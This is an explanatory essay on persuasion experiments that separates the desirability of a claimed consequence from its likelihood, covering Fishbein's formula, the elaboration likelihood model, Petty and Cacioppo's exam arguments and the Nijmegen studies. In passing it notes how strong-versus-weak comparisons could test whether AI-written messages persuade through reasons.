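# Desirability and likelihood as two parts of argument strength in persuasion experiments

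## The two questions behind an argument from consequences

Persuasion research is the part of social psychology that studies how messages change attitudes. An attitude is how favourably or unfavourably someone regards a thing, such as a product, a policy or another person. Many of the messages that researchers have tested recommend an action by pointing to its consequences. For example, a message might say that if you wear sunscreen, your skin will look better when you are old, or that if the city builds separate bicycle lanes, it will have fewer accidents. O'Keefe (2010), in *The Argumentative Structure of Some Persuasive Appeal Variations*, gives both examples and reduces them to a conditional, with the recommended action in the "if" part and a desirable outcome in the "then" part.

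Philosophers of argument had identified this form of argument well before that. Perelman called it a "pragmatic argument" in 1959. Walton later called it the argument from consequences, and included the negative version, where a speaker rejects an action because it would have bad consequences. Arguments of this form are very common. O'Keefe cites work by Schellens and de Jong, who found them in all 20 of the public information brochures they examined, while only six appealed to an authority.

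A reader might resist the sunscreen argument because she doesn't much care how her skin looks at seventy, or because she cares but doubts that sunscreen will make the difference. The first reason concerns desirability, meaning how good or bad the audience finds the claimed consequence, and the second concerns likelihood, meaning how probable the audience thinks it is that the action leads to that consequence. *The Perceived and Actual Persuasiveness of Different Types of Inductive Arguments* (1998) treats the strength of such an argument as depending only on these two things, so the best case for an action is that it will certainly bring about something people want.

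Experimenters who compare "strong" with "weak" arguments have often not separated the desirability of a consequence from its likelihood. This now matters outside the psychology laboratory because AI systems write persuasive messages, and it would be good to know whether the people they persuade are responding to reasons or to something else.

### A formula for the two together

The social psychologist Martin Fishbein combined desirability and likelihood in a formula in 1963. As Wyer and Albarracin (2005), in *Belief formation, organization, and change*, present it:

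attitude = Σ bᵢeᵢ

For an attitude towards an action, bᵢ is the person's belief that consequence i will occur, expressed as a subjective probability from 0 to 1. The evaluation eᵢ is how good or bad the person finds that consequence, on a scale such as −3 to +3. The attitude is the sum of the products bᵢeᵢ over all the consequences the person has in mind. Fishbein borrowed the idea largely from theories of choice in which people weight the worth of each outcome by their chance of getting it. Psychologists call such models expectancy-value models.

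One proposal that attitude researchers have used since about 1980 is a comprehensive exam that university students would have to pass before graduating. Suppose a student rates the desirability of higher starting salaries for graduates at +3 and of higher enrolment at her university at +0.5, and gives each a 0.6 chance (b) of following from the exam. The salary argument is then worth 1.8 to her and the enrolment argument 0.3. The salary argument would be worth 2.4 if good evidence raised b to 0.8, but only 1.2 if the evidence was so thin that b was 0.4.

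| Argument for the exam | b | e | b × e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher salaries | 0.6 | +3 | 1.8 |
| Higher enrolment | 0.6 | +0.5 | 0.3 |
| Higher salaries, good evidence | 0.8 | +3 | 2.4 |
| Higher salaries, thin evidence | 0.4 | +3 | 1.2 |

An experimenter who needs a strong message and a weak one could vary the consequence (salaries or enrolment) or the quality of the evidence (good or thin). Either pair of messages would produce a clear difference in attitude, and the experimenter could label either pair "strong" and "weak". Readers could not tell from the attitude scores alone which pair the students had read. A student who scores 1.2, for example, may be giving a 0.4 chance to a consequence she rates at +3, or a 0.8 chance to one she rates at +1.5.

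Because the formula multiplies likelihood by desirability, the effect of each depends on the other. Raising b from 0.4 to 0.8 adds 1.2 to the attitude when the consequence is a better salary, but only 0.2 when it is higher enrolment. Smith-McLallen (2005) says in *Is it true? (When) does it matter?* that expectancy-value theories predict this interaction. If a student is indifferent to a consequence, evidence that it will happen won't change her attitude. If she dislikes the consequence, such as greater student anxiety that she rates at −1, better evidence that the exam would cause it weakens the case for the exam.

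The formula is an idealisation. Presumably nobody does the multiplication in their head, and Wyer and Albarracin discuss evidence that moods unrelated to the object also affect attitudes toward it. Someone in a good mood, for example, may like the exam a little more. Still, the formula is hard to do without as a way of keeping track of desirability and likelihood.

### How evidence gets into the formula

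Fishbein's b is only a number. Nothing in his formula explains how a piece of evidence raises it, and for that one needs a second model, which goes back to the psychologist William McGuire in 1960. Areni (2002), in *The Proposition-Probability Model of Argument Structure and Message Acceptance*, writes it like this, where "data" means the evidence that the writer of the message offers:

p(claim) = p(claim | data) × p(data) + p(claim | not data) × p(not data)

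The claim is that the exam will raise salaries. Suppose the data are salary figures from a university that already has the exam. A student thinks the figures are probably genuine, so p(data) is 0.8. If they are genuine, she gives the claim a 0.95 chance of being true. If they are not, she still gives it a 0.2 chance on general grounds. Her belief in the claim is therefore 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8. Now replace the figures with one graduate's story. She is just as sure that the graduate is telling the truth, but a true story would lead her to give the claim only a 0.45 chance. Her belief drops to 0.45 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.4. These are the two values of b in the lower half of the table.

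Evidence can fail because a reader thinks the data are false, or because the reader accepts the data but sees no connection with the claim. Areni gives the example of a telephone company's advertisement, which claimed that customers would save more because the company was online and had lower overheads. A reader can believe that the overheads are lower and still wonder why the company would pass the savings on.

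The last term of the equation covers any reasons readers supply for themselves, so a reader can reject an argument and still accept its conclusion. Areni adds that people do not reliably adjust their beliefs as the equation requires. The equation gives the probability that should follow from a reader's other beliefs, which may differ from the probability the reader ends up with.

Areni and Lutz (1988), in *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model*, drew on McGuire and Fishbein to split argument quality into desirability, which they called "argument valence", and likelihood, which they called "argument strength". The second name has caused some confusion because it more naturally refers to the overall merit of an argument, including desirability.

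### Three things that go by the name of likelihood

The word "likelihood" can itself refer to three different things in a persuasion experiment.

Likelihood support is the evidence a writer gives that an action leads to a consequence. Van Enschot, Hustinx and Hoeken (2002), in *A Normative and Empirical Approach to Petty and Cacioppo's 'Strong' and 'Weak' Arguments*, varied it for a claim about graduates' salaries. Some readers saw examples from the universities of Brussels and Leuven, while others saw a single example from a hotel and catering school, which isn't a university. The promised benefit was the same in both versions.

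Stated probability is how certain the writer claims the consequence is, regardless of the evidence. O'Keefe illustrates it with sentences that are identical except for whether the desirable consequence will "certainly", "probably" or "possibly" occur. A writer can use "certainly" without any evidence, or cautiously use "possibly" even after a large study.

An experimenter can rewrite an argument's evidence and adverbs at will, but can only measure the reader's perceived likelihood, Fishbein's b, by asking. Perceived likelihood can differ from the stated likelihood even when that is given as a plain number. Wyer and Albarracin describe an experiment by Windschitl, Martin and Flugstad in which participants read about two diseases that were equally common among women, one of which was much more common among men. When asked about a particular woman, participants put her chance of having that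 disease below the figure they had just read, and her chance of having the other above it. The comparison with men shifted their estimates even though it had no bearing on her risk.

If an experimenter replaces "may" with "will" and attitudes don't change, that doesn't show that readers are indifferent to likelihood. Perhaps they reasonably ignored the change in wording because no evidence came with it.

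### The elaboration likelihood model

Most experiments with strong and weak arguments come out of the elaboration likelihood model, a theory that Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the late 1970s and early 1980s. "Likelihood" has another meaning in this name, the chance that a reader will think about the message. Findings in the field conflicted at the time. An expert source, for instance, had increased persuasion in some experiments, made no difference in others and reduced it in still others, and nobody could predict which would happen.

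Petty and Cacioppo (1986), in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, explain the disorder by distinguishing two routes to a changed attitude. On the central route, a reader thinks about the arguments and judges their merit. On the peripheral route, the reader takes a shortcut, such as trusting an expert or being impressed by the number of arguments without examining them. The two routes are the ends of a scale of elaboration, their term for how much a person thinks about the content of a message. They compare the ends to a student who has studied for a multiple-choice test and checks each answer against what he knows, and one who hasn't studied and picks "b" because "c" has already come up twice.

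A reader needs both the ability and the motivation to think about a message to take the central route. Distraction and knowing nothing about the subject both lower ability. Experimenters usually manipulate motivation by varying involvement, which is how much the issue matters to the reader personally. Van Enschot and colleagues told some students in Nijmegen that their own university would introduce a new oral exam the following year, and told others that the University of Leiden would do so in about ten years. O'Keefe describes a 1981 experiment in which Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman varied involvement, the expertise of the source and the quality of the arguments. Readers with more at stake were influenced more by argument quality and less by expertise.

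Researchers can't observe elaboration directly, so they infer it from how differently readers respond to strong and weak arguments. Careful reading should make the merits of a strong argument and the flaws of a weak one more apparent. An attentive reader should end up more favourable after the strong version and less favourable after the weak one, while an inattentive reader will hardly notice which version she has. Suppose uninvolved readers rate the exam at +1.0 after strong arguments and +0.8 after weak ones, while involved readers rate it at +2.0 and −0.2. The average is 0.9 in both groups, so a researcher who looked only at averages would conclude that involvement had no effect. But the gap between the two ratings is 0.2 for uninvolved readers and 2.2 for involved ones, which researchers read as a sign of more careful thought. If involvement had only made readers friendlier to the exam,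 both ratings would have risen and the gap would have stayed the same.

The evidence for the general pattern is decent. Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model* reports that a 2015 meta-analysis by Carpenter, covering 134 effects, broadly confirmed the model's central prediction. Critics still dispute whether the two routes are separate processes or one process that handles both easy and hard information. This dispute probably doesn't matter much for interpreting the gap, which only requires assuming that people who think more are better at telling strong arguments from weak ones.

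Petty and Cacioppo tested messages beforehand on people whom they had told to think carefully, and classed a message as strong if it brought out mostly favourable thoughts. They used thought listing, in which readers write down their thoughts about a message and coders mark each one as favourable, unfavourable or neutral. O'Keefe (1995), in *Argumentation studies and dual-process models of persuasion*, objected that this defines quality by its effect and supplies no independent standard of a good argument. He thought the strong messages were in fact better argued, but he also found it plausible that people notice some kinds of flaw and miss others, even when they are trying.

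The definition is good enough for Petty and Cacioppo's purpose, but it treats a wide gap as a sign that people were thinking without showing what they were thinking about. Petty and Cacioppo also define an argument very broadly, as any information that lets people judge a thing on whatever dimensions are central to them. In one of their examples, a cigarette advertisement shows a couple riding through majestic mountains. They count the scenery as relevant information about the brand for teenage smokers who care about their image. So a reader can be on the central route, thinking hard, but only about how much she would like what is on offer.

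### Responding to reasons

Philosophers are concerned instead with whether someone changed their mind for good reasons. McKenna (2025), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, starts from Mitchell and Douglas's definition of rational persuasion. It requires that the persuader bring about the new attitude only by giving reasons, that the other person adopt it because they recognise at least some of those reasons, and that the persuader intend all of this. Suppose someone hears a case for higher taxes, does some research and comes to agree because of what they found. The persuader got the desired result, but the person was not responding to the persuader's reasons.

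We therefore cannot tell how a message worked just by inspecting it. McKenna points out that readers may accept a message full of arguments because its conclusion suits their political values, or may give the arguments extra weight for the same reason. Conversely, a video of a factory farm with hardly any narration can give viewers real reasons to object to factory farming, and those who change their minds may be rational to do so.

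It is better to look at whether a person changes her mind more when the reasons are better, a property called reason-responsiveness. A single reader's agreement with one message is no evidence either way, because that would also require knowing how she would have responded to a worse message. An experiment can make this comparison for groups by randomly giving some readers a strong message and others a weak one, as Petty and Cacioppo were already doing.

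Researchers who worry about manipulation by AI have good reason to compare strong and weak versions of a message. A language model can supply arguments, figures and case studies for nearly any position on request, so the presence of reasons in its messages is poor evidence that the reasons persuaded anyone. Readers might be responding to fluent prose, length or a general trust in the machine. If the weak version of an AI-written message persuades people as much as the strong version, some factor like these is probably persuading them. If the strong version persuades them more, they seem to be paying attention to the reasons. The comparison also requires only the readers' responses, whereas Mitchell and Douglas's definition depends on what the persuader intends, and it is unclear how to apply that to a language model.

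A reader who responds only to attractive promises would still pass this test. Suppose a student assigns a 0.6 chance to every promised consequence, whatever the evidence. She would value the salary argument at 1.8 and the enrolment argument at 0.3, and that gap would make her look responsive to reasons. But she would value the salary argument at 1.8 whether the evidence for it was good or thin.

She is at least partly responsive, because she has read the message and weighed the benefits it offers. A good outcome is a reason to favour whatever brings it about, provided that it does bring it about. But a manipulator can persuade her by inventing benefits, and a test that compares an argument about salaries with one about enrolment cannot distinguish her from a reader who would have asked for evidence.

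## The senior comprehensive exam arguments and what separates strong from weak

Petty and Cacioppo wrote nine strong and nine weak arguments for the senior comprehensive exam, which would have tested American students on what they had learned in their major. Each argument was a short paragraph, and other researchers reused them. Van Enschot and colleagues list four papers from 1979 to 1984 that used these arguments to confirm that involved readers respond more to strong arguments than to weak ones. They think this claim depends largely on the exam arguments.

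### How a message came to count as strong

Petty and Cacioppo wrote many arguments for the exam, some that seemed compelling to them and some that seemed specious, and asked students to rate how persuasive each one was. They put the highest-rated arguments into a strong message and the lowest-rated into a weak one. To pass the thought-listing test, the strong message then had to produce mostly favourable thoughts in new groups of students, and the weak one mostly unfavourable thoughts.

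By this definition, a weak message must make careful readers think of more objections than points in its favour, so an argument that only leaves them indifferent doesn't qualify. This gave Petty and Cacioppo a reason to pick arguments that would annoy people.

The first strong argument is based on a five-year study at Duke University by the National Scholarship Achievement Board. After Duke introduced comprehensive exams, its undergraduates' grade point average rose by 31%, compared with 8% at similar universities without the exams. The writer attributes the difference to students working harder and faculty teaching better, and expects the exams to bring other universities the same benefits.

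This argument does well on both desirability and likelihood. Students want better grades, and a 31% rise is large enough to turn an average of 2.5 on the American four-point scale into nearly 3.3. The evidence includes a comparison group, whose grades rose by 8%. Without it, a reader could suppose that grades were rising just as much everywhere. The writer makes a fairly modest claim about probability, saying only that similar benefits elsewhere are "likely", and relies on the figures to persuade.

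The argument still leaves other explanations open. Duke might have changed something else in those five years, or professors might have begun to mark more generously once their students had another exam to pass. Van Enschot and colleagues suggest that students may have stopped wasting time on irrelevant subjects, which would also raise their grades.

One weak argument is that the exam would increase students' anxiety, and another is that it would bring them more support from their parents. Parental support is pleasant, but it is not a good reason to make everyone take an exam. Most students would rather avoid anxiety, so they could reasonably take that argument as a point against the proposal.

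In 1981, Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman described the difference between the two sets in another way. They said the strong arguments contained persuasive evidence in the form of statistics and data, while the weak ones contained quotations, personal opinions and examples. This describes a difference in likelihood support. A reader who hadn't seen the arguments would think the experimenters had varied only the quality of the evidence, when they had also changed what the exam was supposed to achieve.

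### True by definition?

If strong arguments are defined as those that bring out favourable thoughts in careful readers, it is unsurprising that careful readers find them persuasive. O'Keefe made this point in a 1990 textbook, which van Enschot and colleagues quote. He compared reporting that strong arguments persuade careful readers more to reporting that bachelors "have been found to be unmarried". He also imagined an experiment in which careful readers were no more persuaded by the strong message than by the weak one. People would conclude, he argued, that the experimenter had chosen the arguments badly or had failed to make participants think, not that the elaboration likelihood model was wrong.

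The comparison is a little unfair because the pretest and the experiment use different people, and the pretest measures thoughts while the experiment measures attitudes. Readers could have had many favourable thoughts and still kept their old opinions. But O'Keefe's main point is right that no result of such an experiment could show that careful readers prefer the worse argument, because whichever argument they preferred would count as the better one.

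Richard Petty and Duane Wegener later replied that the exam arguments are a tool for finding out how much people are thinking, not a theory of what makes an argument cogent. Similarly, a teacher who wants to know whether her class has read a novel can use questions that careful readers answered correctly last year, without a theory of what makes a question hard.

For many experiments this reply is good enough. Macmillan's textbook figure *Systematic and Heuristic Persuasion* shows the results of the 1981 experiment by Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, in which the expert source was a Princeton professor and the inexpert one a high school student. Among motivated students, the professor persuaded no more than the high school student, and among unmotivated ones, the strong arguments persuaded no more than the weak ones. O'Keefe's joke about bachelors doesn't apply to this result. The definition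 guarantees a gap between strong and weak arguments among people who think carefully, but not that students will think more carefully when the exam affects them, or that students with nothing at stake will defer to a professor.

The reply is less useful to someone who wants to write a persuasive message. Areni, in *The Effects of Structural and Grammatical Variables on Persuasion*, complains that researchers have generally treated argument quality as "an expedient methodological tool" and have explained the difference between strong and weak arguments by citing pretest results or offering ad hoc interpretations. An advertiser can learn from a pretest which message works better, but not how to write another effective one.

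It also fails when people draw conclusions about reasons. O'Keefe's 1995 essay shows how easy this step is to take. In the first half, he is reassured that the research seems to show people are at least sometimes swayed by "the force of the better argument". In the second half, he says that nobody can yet claim this without an independent standard, though he considers it the most plausible hypothesis. He also separates two questions that are easy to confuse, why the strong messages worked and what makes an argument good. They have the same answer only if the strong messages worked because they were good arguments.

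The arguments may cause a problem even when they serve only to measure thinking, because involvement could widen the gap between strong and weak messages without making anyone read more carefully. People care more about consequences that will happen to them. Suppose a student gives every consequence a 0.6 chance. When the exam is for another university, she rates higher salaries at +1.5 and greater anxiety at −0.5, so the two arguments are worth 0.9 and −0.3 to her. When the exam is for her own university, both ratings double, and the arguments are worth 1.8 and −0.6. The gap grows from 1.2 to 2.4, although she has thought no harder about the evidence.

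Distraction is a cleaner manipulation in this respect. O'Keefe mentions experimenters who played static or beeps over a recorded message, or had listeners monitor a bank of flashing lights. These distractions presumably don't make people want a high salary any less, so if they narrow the gap in persuasiveness between strong and weak arguments, they probably do so by interfering with people's thinking.

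### What the participants saw

Areni and Lutz were the first to test which part of argument strength differed between the strong and weak exam arguments. They had participants judge the arguments on both desirability and likelihood, and the two sets differed only in desirability. Areni and Lutz concluded that Petty and Cacioppo had varied desirability alone and called it argument quality.

If that is right, a decade of experiments showed less than they seemed to. They showed that involved students could tell an attractive consequence from an unattractive one, but left open whether those students could also tell good evidence from bad, because participants found the two sets of arguments equally believable.

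Areni and Lutz suspected that the result would be different for likelihood. To judge whether an exam will raise salaries, a reader has to assess a probability and check that the reasoning is coherent, but she only has to know what she wants to judge whether higher salaries would be nice. They therefore expected people to need more motivation and ability to find weaknesses in likelihood than in desirability, and they recommended experiments that varied likelihood.

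The finding is limited because the ratings measured perceived likelihood, which depends on a reader's other beliefs about exams as well as the evidence in the message. Equal likelihood ratings therefore don't imply that the evidence in the two sets of arguments was equally good.

### What the argumentation specialists saw

Van Enschot and colleagues assessed the evidence itself using a method that Schellens and Verhoeven published in 1994. It sorts arguments into types and supplies critical questions for each. Two judges, one of them a lecturer in argumentation, applied it to all eighteen arguments, with some general advice from Verhoeven. This provided the independent standard that O'Keefe had called for.

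At the top level, all eighteen are arguments from consequences, but they differ in their supporting reasoning. The Duke argument, for example, relies partly on the explanation that grades went up because students worked harder and faculty taught better. The judges asked whether there was reason to doubt that grades had gone up (no), whether harder work and better teaching were necessary for the rise (no), and whether other explanations were plausible (yes). They then scored each answer as favourable to the argument, unfavourable or neutral.

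Finally, they divided the questions according to whether they concerned the link between the exam and the consequence or the desirability of the consequence.

| Share of all answers | Strong arguments | Weak arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood, favourable | 54.83% | 35.31% |
| Likelihood, unfavourable | 2.99% | 14.58% |
| Desirability, favourable | 34.84% | 36.10% |
| Desirability, unfavourable | 0.00% | 10.73% |
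| Both together, favourable | 89.66% | 71.41% |
| Both together, unfavourable | 3.10% | 25.30% |

The strong set did better than the weak set overall, as O'Keefe had expected, and on both desirability and likelihood. Even with only nine arguments in each set, every difference in the table was statistically significant at the 1% level, except for favourable answers on desirability, which were about equally common in both sets.

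The percentages for likelihood and desirability add up almost exactly to the totals, so they must be shares of all the answers. The strong arguments' 54.83% for likelihood is therefore a share of all the answers, not just those on likelihood. With neutral answers left out and each part taken separately, the strong arguments passed about 95% of the likelihood questions and 100% of the desirability questions, while the weak ones passed about 71% and 77%. By this calculation, the weak set falls short by roughly the same amount on each part.

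Van Enschot and colleagues don't mention hiding from the judges which arguments were strong, and the judges could probably have guessed. The count of unfavourable answers also ignores how serious each flaw was, so a slightly dubious source and a complete non sequitur could each add one. Still, the difference in unfavourable answers on likelihood is nearly fivefold, and it fits what Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman had said about statistics and personal opinions. It seems safe to accept that the weak arguments had weaker evidence.

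### How both findings can be true

Participants thought the strong and weak arguments were equally likely to be right about the consequences, but specialists found that the weak ones gave much worse support for those predictions. Van Enschot and colleagues explain the difference by saying that participants missed flaws in the weak arguments. Specialists with a list of critical questions will find gaps in the reasoning that an ordinary student misses. If this is right, Petty and Cacioppo changed both desirability and likelihood, but their readers noticed only the change in desirability.

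Another possibility is that the strong arguments gave good evidence for consequences that needed it, while the weak arguments gave poor evidence for consequences that were plausible anyway. Anyone can believe that a compulsory exam would make students anxious, even without decent evidence. It is harder to believe that one would raise grades by 31%, so a writer who claims this needs to cite a study.

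McGuire's equation shows how this could produce equal ratings. Suppose a student thinks there is a 0.8 chance that the Duke figures are genuine. She gives the claim about grades a 0.8 chance if they are and a 0.1 chance if they aren't, so her belief in it is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.66. For the claim about anxiety, suppose the evidence is one person's opinion, which she thinks has a 0.6 chance of being accurate. She gives the claim a 0.7 chance if the opinion is accurate and still gives it 0.6 if it isn't, because exams do make people anxious. Her belief is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.66 again. She has weighed the evidence for both claims correctly and rates them as equally likely.

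So the ratings that Areni and Lutz collected fit both readers who miss bad evidence and readers who notice it but don't need it. To tell these apart, an experimenter has to keep the consequence the same and change only the evidence for it. Van Enschot and colleagues did this in Nijmegen, and Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken did it again in *Argument quality and persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model*, where they also varied desirability.

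The specialists' method also has a weakness, because it records whether a consequence is desirable but not how desirable it is. A judge will answer yes for both higher salaries and parental support, which would explain why the two sets received about the same share of favourable answers on desirability. Students who rate how good each consequence would be can show that they want the higher salary much more. The true difference in desirability is therefore probably larger than the table shows.

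### Weak arguments outside the exam

Other studies have used weak arguments like those in the exam material. Hoeken, Hornikx and Linders examined such arguments in *The Importance and Use of Normative Criteria to Manipulate Argument Quality* (2020). Some mentioned consequences that were merely less favourable than those in the strong version. Others mentioned consequences that were irrelevant to the participants, or undesirable ones, which made the argument one against the proposal.

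A student who turns against the exam because she learns it will make her anxious has believed the message and responded sensibly to a drawback. Psychologists usually take a drop in attitudes after a weak message as a sign that people noticed bad reasoning, but it can also come from reactions like hers.

Researchers still choose arguments by pretest. For *The paradox of argument strength* (2024), 55 students used a five-point scale from weak to strong to rate 21 arguments for giving young adults a full-body health check. Early detection of cardiovascular disease rated highest, with a mean of 4.55. The three lowest-rated arguments were a free video on lowering cholesterol (1.82), some insight into how a hospital works (1.47) and a break in the daily routine (1.45). The researchers used the top argument as the strong one and the bottom three as the weak ones. The ratings of the strong and weak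 arguments differed by more than three and a half standard deviations.

In this case the strong arguments may even describe less likely consequences than the weak ones. A health check is practically certain to break up your day, and if the clinic promises a free video, you will presumably get one. A healthy 22-year-old, however, will most likely learn from a check that nothing is wrong with her heart. The students apparently called an argument strong when its consequence was important, even if it was unlikely in any one case. This is quite rational, since a small chance of catching a heart problem early is worth more than a certain break in the day. A pretest of "strength" can therefore select almost entirely for desirability without the researchers intending it.

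### Asking people how strong an argument is

Thought listing is laborious, and coders can disagree about what counts as a favourable thought. In 2011 Zhao, Strasser, Cappella, Lerman and Fishbein published the perceived argument strength scale, a questionnaire to replace thought listing. Fishbein is also known for the expectancy-value formula, so one might expect the scale to measure likelihood and desirability separately.

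They designed it for public service advertisements. These often convey their argument partly through pictures, so someone first has to summarize it in a single statement. Research assistants and faculty members each wrote descriptions of an anti-drug advertisement's argument, and the authors compared these and settled on a final version. Respondents then rated that statement on nine items.

The items appear in the Office on Smoking and Health's *Guidance on Smoking Images in Counter-Marketing Ads* (2014), which recommends testing arguments this way. It warns that a picture of a cigarette or an ashtray can make smokers crave a cigarette, and that an ad with such images needs an argument strong enough to make up for it. One of its sample arguments is that every cigarette you smoke damages your lungs.

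Respondents first say whether the statement is a believable reason for the behaviour, whether it is a convincing one, and whether the reason is important to them. They then say whether it made them more confident about how best to do the behaviour, and whether it would help their friends. Next, they say whether it put thoughts in their mind about wanting to do it, and whether it put thoughts there about not wanting to. These two items are in effect a tick-box version of thought listing. Finally, respondents say how much they agree with the statement overall and whether the reason is strong or weak.

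"Believable" comes closest to likelihood, and "important to me" comes closest to desirability. Most of the other items combine the two. A smoker might call a reason weak because she doubts it or because she doesn't care about it, and we can't tell which from her answer. Averaging the items loses even the distinction between "believable" and "important to me". A smoker who rates a reason 5 on the first and 1 on the second has the same total for those two items as a smoker who rates it 1 and 5.

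Hornikx, Weerman and Hoeken (2022), in *An exploratory test of an intuitive evaluation method of perceived argument strength*, tested the scale on arguments that varied in desirability and likelihood. They wrote four versions of an argument for each of 24 proposals, such as subsidies for eco-friendly washing machines. They varied desirability by saying that water bills would fall either significantly or slightly, and likelihood by attributing the evidence to either a committee of the European Parliament or the washing machine manufacturer Miele. The 121 Dutch participants rated the arguments from 1 to 7 on eight of the scale's nine items, all except the one about friends.

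| Mean perceived argument strength | Better evidence | Poorer evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Larger benefit | 4.47 | 3.96 |
| Smaller benefit | 4.06 | 3.93 |

Ratings rose with both the size of the benefit and the quality of the evidence. A larger benefit raised the rating by 0.41 when the evidence was good but by only 0.03 when it was poor, the kind of interaction Fishbein's formula predicts. A larger benefit with poor evidence scored 3.96 and a smaller benefit with good evidence scored 4.06, so a campaign designer could not tell from a score of about 4 whether an argument needed better evidence or a larger benefit.

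Some of the changes were also hard to assign to either desirability or likelihood. In an argument about recognising child abuse early, Hornikx and colleagues varied desirability by saying that early recognition would prevent long-term damage in "most" or "some" cases, and likelihood by saying that it would reduce the chance of such damage by 83% or 7%. One could just as well swap these labels, since "most cases" sounds like a probability and an 83% reduction is a much bigger benefit than a 7% one.

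The ratings suggest that ordinary readers can respond to differences in evidence, at least when the differences are this obvious and someone has asked them to evaluate the argument. Participants also did so under time pressure, in another task that gave them 100 seconds to sort eight arguments into strong and weak by pressing a key. They called 61% of the arguments with better evidence strong, compared with 54% of those with poorer evidence. The figures were 63% for arguments with larger benefits and 53% for those with smaller benefits.

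But when Hornikx and colleagues asked participants how far they agreed with the proposals, neither change made a significant difference. Average agreement was between 4.80 and 4.92 for all four versions. Arguments that scored higher on the scale tended to support proposals that people agreed with more, but that may partly be because those proposals were more appealing to begin with. The experiment can't establish that people recognise good evidence without letting it influence them, because agreement didn't differ significantly with the size of the benefit either, and only about five people rated each argument on each measure.

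## The Nijmegen experiments that varied desirability and likelihood separately

The exam arguments differ in both consequences and evidence, so researchers who use them unchanged can't tell which persuaded people. A group at the University of Nijmegen in the Netherlands therefore wrote new versions, changing only the evidence in the first experiment and changing the evidence and consequences independently in the second. Students responded to the consequences but not, as far as the group could tell, to the evidence. This fits what Areni and Lutz had suspected, but the evidence had much less chance to make a difference in these experiments than the consequences did.

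### Changing only the evidence

Van Enschot and colleagues gave 60 Nijmegen students a text in favour of a compulsory oral exam before graduation. Every student read about the same three benefits: higher grades, better teaching and higher starting salaries. The strong version followed Petty and Cacioppo's strong arguments, but the researchers repaired some flaws they had found in them. For the weak version, they weakened the evidence for each benefit, using the critical questions from argumentation theory to decide what would weaken it.

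In both versions, average grades had risen by 34% at a university with the exam. The weak version had one extra sentence, stating that this university had replaced all its lectures with tutorials in the same period. A careful reader should wonder whether the tutorials had raised the grades. For the claim about teaching, the strong version cited the Ministry of Education and the weak one cited a teacher at Ghent University, who is not a neutral judge of whether his own teaching has improved. For the claim about salaries, the weak version cited the hotel and catering school.

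In each group, half the students read that the exam was coming to their own university and half read that it was coming to Leiden, which made four versions of the text with 15 readers each. After reading, the students spent three minutes writing down their thoughts and then labelled each one positive, negative or neutral. They also rated the exam on four five-point scales, such as good to bad and sensible to not sensible.

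The quality of the evidence made no detectable difference to the students' attitudes. The F statistic, which compares the differences between groups with the variation within them, was below 1 for evidence, for involvement and for the combination of the two. Chance alone produces values of around 1. Students who read the flawed evidence also listed about as many positive and negative thoughts as the others. The thought listing seems to have worked, because students whose thoughts were more positive on balance liked the exam more (a correlation of 0.59).

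Only 2 of the 302 thoughts mentioned the flaws. Van Enschot and colleagues infer that students didn't notice them, rather than noticing and not caring. Only half the students had any flaws to find, so a fairer figure is 2 out of roughly 150, which is still very few. There was also no sign that the weak version left students less favourable to the exam, as it should have if they had doubted the impartiality of the teacher in Ghent and discounted his opinion, but written only about more pressing concerns, such as having an extra exam.

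The involvement manipulation was weak. Students who expected the exam at their own university reported more involvement, but the difference (t = 1.82) is significant only on a one-sided test. They also had fewer positive thoughts about the exam. Some of them rated it as sensible and good but also as unwanted and unpleasant, and van Enschot and colleagues suggest that students who would have to sit the exam found it less desirable. If so, involvement changed how much students wanted the exam, separately from how hard they thought about the arguments for it.

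### Changing the consequence as well

Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken report the second experiment in *Argumentkwaliteit en overtuigingskracht in het Elaboration Likelihood Model* (2006). They told 120 first-year students that the university newspaper wanted readers' help in judging the quality of an article it was about to publish. The article announced an oral exam at the end of the bachelor's degree, either at Nijmegen in the coming academic year or at Groningen ten years later. It gave three arguments for the exam, and these arguments differed between versions as follows.

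| More desirable consequence | Less desirable consequence | Better support | Poorer support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher grades | More fear of failure | Figures from a large study | One student's testimony |
| Better teaching | Lectures 15 minutes longer | A large survey | One teacher's account |
| Higher starting salaries | More frequent changes of job | Experience at six other universities | Experience at one vocational college |

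Each student read three consequences from the same column and three pieces of support from the same column. With the two levels of involvement, this gave eight versions, again with 15 readers each.

The poorer support was blatantly poor. In Hustinx and colleagues' sample text, a student, Anke Person, thinks she owes her distinction to the oral exam. A Mr Anderson, who teaches in Stockholm, says his students have rated him more highly since the exam was introduced. The salary evidence compares graduates of a teacher training college with graduates of universities that have the exam, and the college graduates start on 17% less. But university graduates might well earn more than college graduates even without an oral exam.

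The students listed their thoughts and then rated the exam on four seven-point scales. The average rating was 3.96 among those who had read about the more desirable consequences and 3.51 among those who had read about the less desirable ones, a significant difference. Students who had read the better support gave an average rating of 3.87, compared with 3.60 for those who had read the poorer support, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.18).

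The listed thoughts followed the same pattern. Students made 123 comments about the quality of the arguments on desirability and only 22 on likelihood. Involved and uninvolved students commented about equally often on desirability (62 and 61 comments), but involved students commented more often on likelihood (15 and 7). Areni and Lutz had expected people to need more motivation to find flaws in likelihood. These counts are consistent with that, but a split of 15 to 7 could easily be chance.

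Involvement did not significantly change the effect of either desirability or evidence on attitudes. The elaboration likelihood model predicts that it should, and it did in the classic experiments with the exam arguments. But this was a weak test of the prediction, because even the involved students reported low involvement and the two groups differed little. On a five-point scale of how much the exam occupied them and mattered to their lives, the involved students averaged 2.57, below the midpoint, and the uninvolved students averaged 2.30. Hustinx and colleagues do mention, however, that some students complained about the new exam afterwards.

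Hustinx and colleagues reason that because desirability affected attitudes, students in both groups must have been reading carefully. But then careful readers ignored the evidence, which the model cannot easily explain. They suggest that the students were motivated but unable to process the evidence, because it was more or less hidden in the text. They cite other research in which strong arguments persuaded people more than weak ones when they stood alone, but not when other information surrounded them. The evidence was hardly hidden in the sample text, though, since a sentence or two of evidence directly follows each claim and the whole case for the exam takes up one short passage.

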